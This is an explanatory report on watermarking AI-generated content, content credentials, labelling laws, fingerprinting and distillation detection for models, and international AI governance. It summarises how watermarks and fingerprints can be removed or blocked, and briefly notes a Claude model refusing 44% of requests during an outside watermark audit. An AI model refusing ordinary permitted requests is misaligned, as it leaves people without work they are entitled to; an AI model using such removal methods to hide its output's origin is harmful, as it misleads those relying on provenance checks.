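People who come across a photograph or an essay online often can't tell whether a person or a machine made it. The 2023 pause letter called for marks that would show the difference, and since August 2026 the EU has legally required companies that offer generative AI there to add them.

A watermark is a statistical signal, hidden in the words or pixels, that software can recognise. Content credentials are signed data attached to a file that record who or what made and edited it. Most follow C2PA, an open standard maintained by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A visible label is a notice that people can read, such as "AI-generated" under a video.

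| Tool | Who adds it | Who can read it | What its absence proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden watermark | The AI company | Whoever has the company's key or access to its detector | Very little; the text may be short, edited or from an unmarked model |
| Content credentials | An AI company, camera or editing program | Anyone with free checking software | Almost nothing; most files never had them, and others have lost them |
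| Visible label | The AI company, the person who posts the content, or the platform | Anyone who looks | Only that nobody added one |

### How a text watermark works

At most points in a text, a language model has several good options for the next word. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes how to hide a signal in the choice among them.

1. Before the model picks a token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the whole vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list.
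2. It raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, and the model then picks as usual. After "Barack", the next word will be "Obama" whichever list it is on. Where many words would do, the extra score often tips the choice towards a green one.
3. A detector with the same key rebuilds the lists for each token of a suspect text and counts the green ones. It does not need the model.

A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens only about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures the excess with this formula:

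z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the average for unmarked text.

With γ = 0.5, a human text of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, should contain around 100 green ones. If the detector counts 128:

z = (128 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.96

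A human text has about a 37 in a million chance of scoring that high. In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, watermarked texts of this length averaged 159.5 green tokens, and a threshold of about 128 caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were predictable passages, such as text the model had memorised.

In practice, detectors can raise more false alarms than the formula predicts, as *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes. One cause is repetition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name 30 times adds 30 green tokens to the count, unless the detector counts each repeated pair only once.

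### SynthID and the watermark in Claude

Raising the scores of green tokens slightly changes what the model writes. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), can avoid this. It draws several candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, and the same token may be drawn more than once. It gives each candidate random scores that depend on the key and the previous four tokens. The candidates then go through a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each match, and the overall winner becomes the next token.

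With two candidates in each match, a token's chance of winning, averaged over the random scores, equals the probability that the model gave it. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but a detector with the key finds that the chosen tokens have unusually high scores.

Google tested the system on live traffic to its Gemini chatbot, comparing about 20 million responses with and without the watermark. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, respectively, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test on a smaller model, watermarking slowed generation by 0.57%. The Gemini trial is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, although Google ran it and outsiders can't check the data. It did not measure how often the detector works.

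Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested detection independently in *Watermarks Without Verification*. They ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and set the detection threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts would be wrongly flagged.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
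| Programs that worked, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that worked, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose, but it may have lowered one model's programming accuracy by three points. Detection on code was barely better than guessing, because a model has few free choices when writing a program. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

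These detection rates are far below the 98.4% of the 2023 experiment, even though this test allowed many more false alarms. The earlier watermark biased the model's word choices more strongly, and the earlier model was probably less certain of its next word. Google also offers a trained detector that might do better than the simple average used here. Still, the test shows that a short text contains little evidence of a watermark. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters of the EU's code on marking discussed a threshold for very short texts with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, a length at which the detector in this test missed most of the marked text.

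Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text in Claude. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the watermark contains no information about the user and is sparser in code and factual passages. The company applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's announcement of the watermark in August 2026 led some customers to cancel their subscriptions, and a tool that supposedly removed it collected more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody had published evidence that the tool worked.

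By December, Anthropic had extended the watermark to many older models, which it lists in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. For some of them, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

An outsider without the key can hardly check a company's watermarking claims. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test for hidden watermarks to Claude in ten configurations and never found one, although Anthropic states that the model is marked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern in Claude Fable 5.1 that two unmarked Claude models lacked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some prompts than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. When Anthropic later marked the other two models, one of them developed a pattern of the same size,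 which suggests that the test had picked up the watermark. But an unmarked open-weight model also showed a pattern that large. A regulator will need access to a company's detector or key to know whether the company is marking its text.

### Watermarks in images

An image can carry a stronger signal than text, since software can change millions of pixels slightly without anyone noticing. Unlike Google's system for text, its system for images marks the finished output. One neural network makes small changes to the picture and a second looks for them later, so the method works with any image generator. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. Other systems add the mark during generation, for example through the random noise from which many image models start.

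An image watermark can also carry a short message, such as a code for the model that made the picture. Google compared several systems by applying ordinary edits to marked images, such as colour changes, compression and cropping, and then reading the message. The best system recovered 99.6% of the bits on average, and the others recovered between 79% and 91%. Random guessing would recover 50%. Under the harshest combinations of edits, the best system recovered 89%. The comparison is rough because the messages differed in length.

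### Deliberate removal

It is much harder to make a watermark survive deliberate attempts to remove it. *WaterPark*, a robustness study cited in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), found that moderate paraphrasing cut the detection of SynthID text from 99.8% to 49.8%. For images, *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) reports that an attacker with moderate resources can push detection below 50% for all three leading families of watermarks added during generation. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that a mark that survives compression may not survive when another model regenerates the image.

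There is also a proof that an attacker who can judge an output's quality and produce rewrites of it can remove any watermark that preserves quality. The proof depends on both assumptions, and it doesn't show that removal is quick or takes little computing power. Nemecek and colleagues say the result rules out a permanent watermark but doesn't make every watermark useless. In practice, someone with a good unwatermarked model for rewriting text could often have used it to write the text in the first place.

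Forgery is a separate problem, and making a watermark more robust can make it worse. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes this trade-off. A watermark that survives small edits also survives an edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence, so a detector may attribute the altered sentence to a company's model even though the model never generated it.

Watermarks are best at identifying AI output from people who aren't trying to hide where it came from. That is still useful, because most people who share an AI picture have no reason to hide that. Watermarks are much less effective against a professional fraudster or a foreign propaganda agency.

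### Signing, editing and checking a file

Content credentials use the same kind of digital signature that protects websites and software updates.

1. The program or camera that creates a file writes a record, for instance that a generative model made the image. It calculates a hash of the image and signs the record and the hash with a private key.
2. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed record of the changes, which refers back to the earlier one.
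3. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks up whether it trusts the organisation that vouched for the signer. If somebody has altered the image without signing the change, the hashes no longer match.

The software will detect changes to this data, but anyone can delete the data altogether, and taking a screenshot removes it unintentionally. A *Washington Post* article reproduced by the AI Incident Database therefore overstates the protection when it calls the data "tamperproof". A valid signature also can't show that a scene was real, because a camera will sign a genuine photograph of a fake picture on a screen.

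Companies have been slow to add machine-readable marks. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for *Missing the Mark* (2025) and found that only 38% marked their output adequately. The European marking duty did not yet apply, so the share should now be higher.

Even a properly marked file often loses its credentials when someone posts it online. In 2025 *The Washington Post* made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and uploaded it to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was AI-generated, and it put the notice where few would look, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. Most of the others removed or ignored the credentials.

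Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that October. It published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled about 30% of them. A second test in March 2026 used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that the results were again inconsistent.

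Some of these failures would be easy to fix. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, noticed that Meta's image generator records its mark in a different part of the file from OpenAI's and Google's. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check that part of the file.

### The labelling laws

Governments have started to require marks, but the laws differ in what they cover and whom they bind.

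| Law | In force | Content covered | Duties of AI companies | Duties of platforms and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems | Text, images, audio, video | Add machine-readable marks | Organisations that publish deepfakes and some public-interest text must label them |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026; platforms from 1 January 2027 | Images, audio, video | Add hidden data, offer a visible label and provide a free detector | Large platforms must show provenance data to users |
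| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Add visible labels and hidden metadata | Platforms check for marks and label suspected AI content; users declare it |
| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Images, audio, video | Add a label and, where feasible, permanent metadata | Large platforms ask users to declare AI content and check their answers |

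Article 50 requires marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The feasibility condition matters because a company could argue that a text watermark that usually fails on short passages is the best anyone can do. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially change the meaning of the user's material. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for developers of general-purpose models, but for small companies the lower figure applies.

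The code of practice on marking explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The code accepts watermarking as one method and commits signatories to providing detectors, but it does not make them share one. A separate duty requires a visible label on text about matters of public interest. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* explains that this duty doesn't cover text that has gone through human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that uses AI to draft an article therefore needs no label if an editor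 checks the article and the newspaper takes responsibility for publishing it.

California's law applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It does not cover text, for which watermarks are least reliable. Each violation carries a penalty of $5,000 a day. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have left this law in place.

China's measures are the most demanding. They forbid people to remove or forge the marks, and they require platforms to sort posts into confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. A user who accepts responsibility for labelling output can still get it without a visible label, but the company must keep a record for at least six months. India initially proposed that a label cover at least 10% of an image, but dropped this from the final rules. A platform that ignores the Indian rules risks losing its legal protection from claims over its users'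 posts.

The EU's Article 50 requires AI companies to mark pictures, but does not itself require social media platforms, where the tests found the most failures, to read the marks and tell their users. China and India already place duties on platforms, and California will do so in January. Requiring platforms to keep marks and display what they find would probably help ordinary users more than a slightly stronger watermark.

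### False accusations

A company chooses who may use its watermark detector. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, police, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and some businesses, but not yet to the general public. A university could therefore use the detector against a student who has no way to run it. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Brittney Ball (2026) objects that most of the people the law is supposed to inform can't use the detectors. There is some reason for caution, because opening them to everyone would also help people check whether they have removed a watermark. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of 13 companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

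Each company has its own key, so a teacher who wants to rule out AI has to check an essay against every company's detector. With 20 detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one flags an honest essay is:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

At 37 false alarms per million, the chance would be about 0.07%. With that stricter threshold, however, the detectors would miss more AI text, especially short passages. *TextSeal* (2026) prefers a statistical test with a known error rate to a trained classifier because a false positive could be a wrongful accusation. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes that audits under Article 50 set separate limits on wrongly attributing a text to AI and wrongly clearing one. Companies have not published how they calibrate their detectors, so outsiders don't know which kind of error they are more willing to accept. Google's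 public detector does allow an "uncertain" result.

People may also be accused unfairly when the detector is right. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will hand in fully watermarked text, because Claude chose every English word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that company press officers could have the same problem with announcements they wrote themselves and had Claude tidy up or translate. If Claude corrects only the grammar, it will usually change too little for the watermark to be detected. OpenAI built a text watermark but said in 2024 that it had held it back, partly because detection might do the most harm to non-native speakers who rely on AI to write. A detected watermark is a fair reason to ask someone how they wrote a text, but it can't show whether they cheated.

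### Privacy

The published version of SynthID-Text carries no message, so its detector can report only how likely it is that the marked model produced a text. Other watermarks can carry an account number. A company could also identify customers without a message by giving each one a different key and checking which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues stress that no outside test can distinguish this arrangement from a single shared key. Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key identifies a user, but customers currently cannot verify this. An accredited auditor with access to the company's key records could, and this would be much easier than judging whether a frontier model is safe.

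Content credentials can record when, where and by whom a photograph was taken. These details help a news agency prove that a picture is authentic, but they could endanger someone filming the police in a dictatorship. The C2PA standard lets people leave them out, so the risk depends mostly on what cameras and apps record by default. China requires hidden labels to include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Officials might be able to identify the user by matching that number to the provider's records.

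### Unmarked models and misplaced trust

A company can watermark everything its own servers generate, but the text watermarks described here are part of the software that runs the model, not of the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that adds no watermark. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* presents the watermark as an option for any language model in a widely used software library, so developers can add it easily but don't have to. Researchers have trained models to produce watermarked text without special software, but further training could weaken the watermark.

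From January 2027, California will forbid sites that host downloadable models to knowingly offer image, audio or video generators that don't add the required hidden data to their output. The rule should improve the default settings of popular models, but it can't recall copies people already have or reach every foreign site, and anyone can still modify a model after downloading it.

As marks on AI content become more common, people may start to trust content without them. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-generated, and the platform labels 30% of those, as in the 2025 test. Of the 940 unlabelled pictures, 140, or about 15%, would be AI-generated. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 20% to about 15%, which is very weak evidence that the picture is real. Deceptive pictures are also less likely than innocent ones to keep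 their marks, so they may be concentrated among the unlabelled pictures.

A valid signature from the photographer's camera is much better evidence that a news photograph is authentic than the absence of an AI mark. Few cameras and phones now in use can provide one. California will require manufacturers to build the option into new devices made for sale in the state from 2028.

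## Tracing leaked and copied models

A watermark can link a text to a model, but it doesn't show where the person running the model got the model. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for provenance systems "to track model leaks". Governments now argue about similar evidence of where models came from. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

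When two models look suspiciously alike, an investigator has to distinguish three cases.

| Case | What the copier had | Best evidence | Possible wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Files the developer never published | Planted fingerprints, or a match between the two sets of weights | Theft |
| Modified copy of an open-weight model | Published files, which the copier trained further | A match between weights or answers | Breach of the licence, or none |
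| Distilled model | Only the original model's answers | The original company's request logs, supported by statistical tests | Breach of the terms of use, or none |

A match between two models' weights doesn't show whether the copying was theft or permitted, so the investigator also has to know whether the developer ever published the weights. Some cases involve both a leak and permitted copying. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

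### Fingerprints planted in advance

A developer can train secret responses into a model before anyone else gets a copy. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method for doing this.

1. A language model writes an ordinary-looking piece of English, which serves as the key.
2. The software ranks the possible next words and skips the likeliest ones, which together make up 80% of the probability. It picks the secret response at random from the next three, so the response is sensible but unusual.
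3. The developer trains the model to give that response to that key, and mixes in ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities.
4. Later, the developer enters many keys into a suspect model and counts how many secret responses come back.

A developer can check for fingerprints in a model running on somebody else's server, because the developer only has to ask it questions. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without much loss of quality. In a separate test, they trained the fingerprinted model further on a standard set of instructions, and 77% of the fingerprints survived when they had planted 1,024, and more than 60% when they had planted 8,192.

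An unrelated model will sometimes give a secret response by luck. The developer chose each response at random from three, so the chance is at most one in three per key. If the developer tries M keys and claims the model when at least m of them match, the chance of a false claim is at most:

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²)

With 100 keys and a threshold of 60 matches, this probability is less than one in a million. A stolen copy that kept 77% of its fingerprints would match about 77 keys, so it would almost certainly be caught.

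The person running the suspect model can see the keys and block them afterwards, so Nasery and colleagues assume that each fingerprint works only once. At 100 keys per check, 1,024 fingerprints would be enough for ten checks.

A developer can also plant different fingerprints in each copy it distributes. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in 2023, and separate fingerprints might have shown whose copy leaked. Several recipients could try to avoid being traced by comparing their copies' outputs and refusing to answer whenever the outputs differ. Nasery and colleagues therefore put each fingerprint in a random subset of the copies, so that colluders have some fingerprints in common. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluders, this method nearly always identified one of them once each copy held about 500 fingerprints.

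Planted fingerprints don't help if a thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, never lets outsiders use the model. A thief who expects fingerprints could also try to remove them by training the model for much longer than Nasery and colleagues did.

### Similarities found afterwards

Many models have no planted fingerprints, so investigators have to compare the models themselves. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of whether two models share an origin that needs only their answers. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than its original training did.

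1. The tester prepares short random prompts, leaving out any with an obvious next word, such as "To be or not to".
2. The tester gives each prompt to the suspect model, its supposed parent and a set of unrelated control models, and records the first token of each answer.
3. The tester calculates how often the suspect agrees with the parent and with each control.
4. A statistical test checks whether the suspect agrees with the parent more than with every control, by a wider margin than chance would explain.

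Suppose the suspect model agrees with its supposed parent on 55% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 50%. Chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in 19,000 tries. At 52% and 50%, chance would produce the gap about once in 17 tries, which is too often for the tester to conclude anything.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, they found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of their matches were correct. When they suspected a particular parent, nearly every match was correct.

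An error rate of 5–10% among matches is high if each match leads to an accusation. Using more prompts doesn't help, because the test also picks up innocent similarities between models trained on similar data. Good controls matter more. Two independent medical models may agree often, so a medical suspect needs to be compared with medical controls. With only four controls chosen at random, the share of correct matches fell to 55% in one collection of models and below 10% in the other. Heavy retraining or deliberate disguise can also hide a model's origin. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, so the error rates may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger.

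An investigator who has both models' weights can test more reliably whether the models are related. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and ordinary training leaves them in their original positions. Zhu and colleagues match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, most units match the unit in the same position, whereas matches between unrelated models are random.

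This test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairings of 21 models. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, over a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. A copier could defeat the test by shuffling the model's units, which does not change its answers. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that realigns the units first. It identified every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers, but its error rate is less certain.

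Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their training started from different random weights, even if one was trained on the other's answers, a practice called distillation. Their tests can therefore help clear a company of copying weights, but not of distillation.

### Detecting distillation

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how well each version predicts those answers. The most likely teacher is the one whose answers the suspect model predicts with the greatest improvement over the earlier version.

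Researchers identified the right teacher for all 19 models they had distilled themselves and for seven publicly available models with a known teacher. This method works only if the teacher is on the list of candidates. When they tested whether distillation had happened at all, they detected it in 13 of the 19. Without examples from a teacher to calibrate the test, only 61% of the results were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

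The method also failed completely when Rawat and colleagues could see the teacher's final answers but not its reasoning. OpenAI and other companies hide some of their models' reasoning, which makes distillation harder to prove as well as harder to do.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the comparison by using the possible teacher model to score answers from the suspect and from unrelated models. Consistently higher scores for the suspect suggest that it was distilled from the teacher. A company could run this test on its own servers without showing its model to anyone.

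Companies can also word a model's answers so that they leave a detectable trace in any model trained on them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing those words. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and code, it gave stronger evidence of copying than earlier methods with little harm to the answers, even when the researchers didn't know the other model's design.

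### The accusation of September 2026

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly evaded regional bans through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among their developers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

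Chan (2026) notes in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the advisory is more detailed than earlier accusations. For instance, it links Moonshot's Kimi K3 to data from Claude Fable 5. But its attribution section lists models, dates and skills without any logs or test results that an outsider could check.

Parts of the list are also puzzling. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of those models is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have downloaded openly.

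Other public evidence supports the general claim. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work is harder to judge. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. But a small amount of distillation can have a large effect. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, about 1,000 answers from a larger model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 39.8% to 53.4%.

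Chan reports that China's foreign ministry called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry said that the claims had no legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique American companies also used. It said China would retaliate against any sanctions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

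The two governments agree that distillation can be legitimate, since the American agencies call it a useful research technique. They disagree about whether these companies got the data improperly, and no test of a finished model can settle that. A model may have learned from Claude's answers because its developer collected them through false accounts, or because somebody else had posted them online.

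Rawat and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top as possible teachers, and R1 also showed traces of o1's unusually frequent use of special characters. This gives the accusation some support, but Rawat and colleagues call the result preliminary and warn that the possible teachers may have learned from one another, so R1 could have picked up o1's traits indirectly. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has made similar accusations.

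A company can use request logs to see which accounts asked for the data and how much they took, although resellers make it harder to identify the customer. It could get stronger evidence by planting a distinctive signal only in its replies to suspicious accounts. If the signal later appeared in a Chinese model, it would link those accounts to that model's training. The agencies recommended subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, but their aim was to make the replies less useful for training.

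### Who could use the evidence

Investigators could use a registry of models to check whether a suspect model matches a registered one. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a Commerce Department report on open-weight models, notes that monitoring their risks would require information from developers and platforms. Registration under the July text of the FRONTIER Act covers companies, not individual models.

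A model registry could hold a hash of each model's weights, a sealed list of fingerprints and the model's answers to a few thousand secret prompts. Platforms such as Hugging Face could then check new uploads against these records. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the hash would catch only exact copies. Platforms would need the fingerprints or secret prompts to detect altered ones. The registry wouldn't have to store the weights, so it would be a less attractive target for thieves, but anyone who stole the fingerprints could block them.

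A registry would also protect companies from false accusations. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some fingerprinting methods are open to false claims of ownership. An accuser could search a rival's model for odd responses and then pretend to have planted them. Requiring accusers to have registered their fingerprints before the rival's release would rule this out.

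A court could order a company to disclose its weights and training records, which would let experts use the stronger tests. A statistical match might be enough to justify such an order, even if it couldn't prove the whole case. But an American court would struggle to enforce the order against a company in China.

An export authority could refuse chip licences based on intelligence that never reaches a court. It can act faster than a court, but it is also more likely to punish the wrong company, especially if it relies on a test that is wrong in 5–10% of matches. The authority should at least show the company the evidence and let the company reply.

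Fingerprints would also help developers meet the FRONTIER Act's duty to report stolen weights. A developer that found its fingerprints in another party's model might learn of a theft it had missed, and the 72-hour deadline for an incident report should start from that discovery. Distillation falls outside this part of the duty because the copier never accesses the weights.

### After a leak

Tracing a leak may identify the culprit, help platforms remove copies and warn businesses not to use the model, but it can't delete the files from private computers. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that developers have very little control over how people use open-weight models. The same is true of a leaked model, which its developer may never have tested for public release.

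A leak can happen quickly. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. By the time an investigator had matched the fingerprints, the thief could have made many copies.

The best time to act is therefore before anyone takes the weights. If the machines holding them could send out only one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing. Developers can also limit how many employees have access to the weights and watch for unusual transfers. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the Defense Department, intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Developers need these protections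 before training ends, because a partly trained model may already be worth stealing.

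## International agencies, certification of countries and chip agreements

An American rule, whether on protecting model weights or anything else, binds only companies that American officials and courts can reach. The EU applies its AI Act to foreign developers that sell in Europe, which works because most foreign developers want to sell there. But a Chinese company that trained a dangerous model and used it only in China would have little to fear from American or EU rules.

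National regulators also can't reassure a rival government. Suppose Congress limited the size of training runs and American inspectors confirmed that every developer had complied. Officials in Beijing would have to take Washington's word for it, and Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese certificate. Each side would have a reason to keep building in case the other was cheating.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four bodies that could fill these gaps. A commission would establish where experts agree about AI's risks. A governance organisation would set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership of governments and companies would spread access to the technology, and a joint project would give safety researchers the compute and models they need. Ho and colleagues see problems with each. Spreading access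 could also spread dangerous abilities, for example, and a joint project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models.

Later proposals divide the work differently.

| Design | Members | Main power | Reason to join | Penalty for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Experts from many countries | Publishes assessments | Shared evidence | None |
| Inspection agency | States with frontier developers | Sets standards and inspects data centres | Assurance about other states; access to AI | A public finding; loss of chips if a chip agreement backs the agency |
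| Certification of countries | Any state | Audits national regulators | Trade with certified countries | Loss of the certificate, then trade limits |
| Secure chips agreement | Chip-producing states and their customers | Controls exports of advanced chips | Continued supply | Supply stops |
| Joint allied project | The US, its allies and AI companies | Trains frontier models at shared sites | A share of the results | Loss of that share |
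| Treaty halting training | A coalition led by the US and China | Bans large training runs and some research | Avoiding a catastrophe | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |

### Inspecting companies or certifying countries

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set standards for frontier AI, monitor whether developers and data centres met them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. The agency would grow out of existing cooperation: national institutes would first test models and share their methods, and governments would then agree on what precautions each risk requires. Inspections of data centres would come last and cover only the largest sites, where inspectors might check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

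The promise of access gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join. But promoting a technology can conflict with policing it, as it did at the US Atomic Energy Commission.

Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of the chip controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency could stop allies from undercutting one another's rules, but it wouldn't reassure the United States and China, the two governments that distrust each other most.

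Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would have an international organisation judge countries instead of companies.

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a country regulates civilian AI.
2. A country passes suitable laws and gives a national regulator the job of enforcing them.
3. The organisation audits the laws and the regulator's work, then certifies the country or refuses to.
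4. Certified countries ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and may also stop selling them chips.

The advantage of certifying countries is that no foreign inspector needs to see a company's weights or code. Aviation works similarly. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart fell short of international standards, and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its law and regained its rating in September 2023. In finance, an international task force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that being listed cut a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

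In both cases, large markets put pressure on countries that needed them. The pressure would be much weaker against the United States, which might not qualify for a certificate in 2026. It has no federal law on frontier models, and its government tests are voluntary. If the standard required testing before release, certified countries would have to stop importing goods made with the help of Claude or GPT, which could include almost anything with software in it. A ban on selling chips would be easier to apply because there are few sellers, but the largest is American.

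### Chips as the incentive

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would similarly bar members from exporting large numbers of the best AI chips to any country that the AI agency found in breach of its standards. Members would resume sales once the country complied.

The agreement would need few founding members, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the essential steps in making these chips. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a registry. The agreement would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips. Later chips might need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, or might need approval from several governments before starting a large training run.

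Belfield argues that a country can't escape a cutoff of chip supplies by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. If the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch's estimate for sales, a country that held 5% of it when supplies stopped would hold 2% a year later and 0.3% after three years. That decline would ruin a company that competes for customers worldwide, but it would do less harm to a government that wanted one dangerous model, since its old chips would still work and better algorithms would let them do more.

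China is also learning to manage without American chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under licence, as the country tries to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. The threat of cutting off chips is strongest while that gap lasts, so a chip agreement that takes ten years to negotiate could come too late to influence China.

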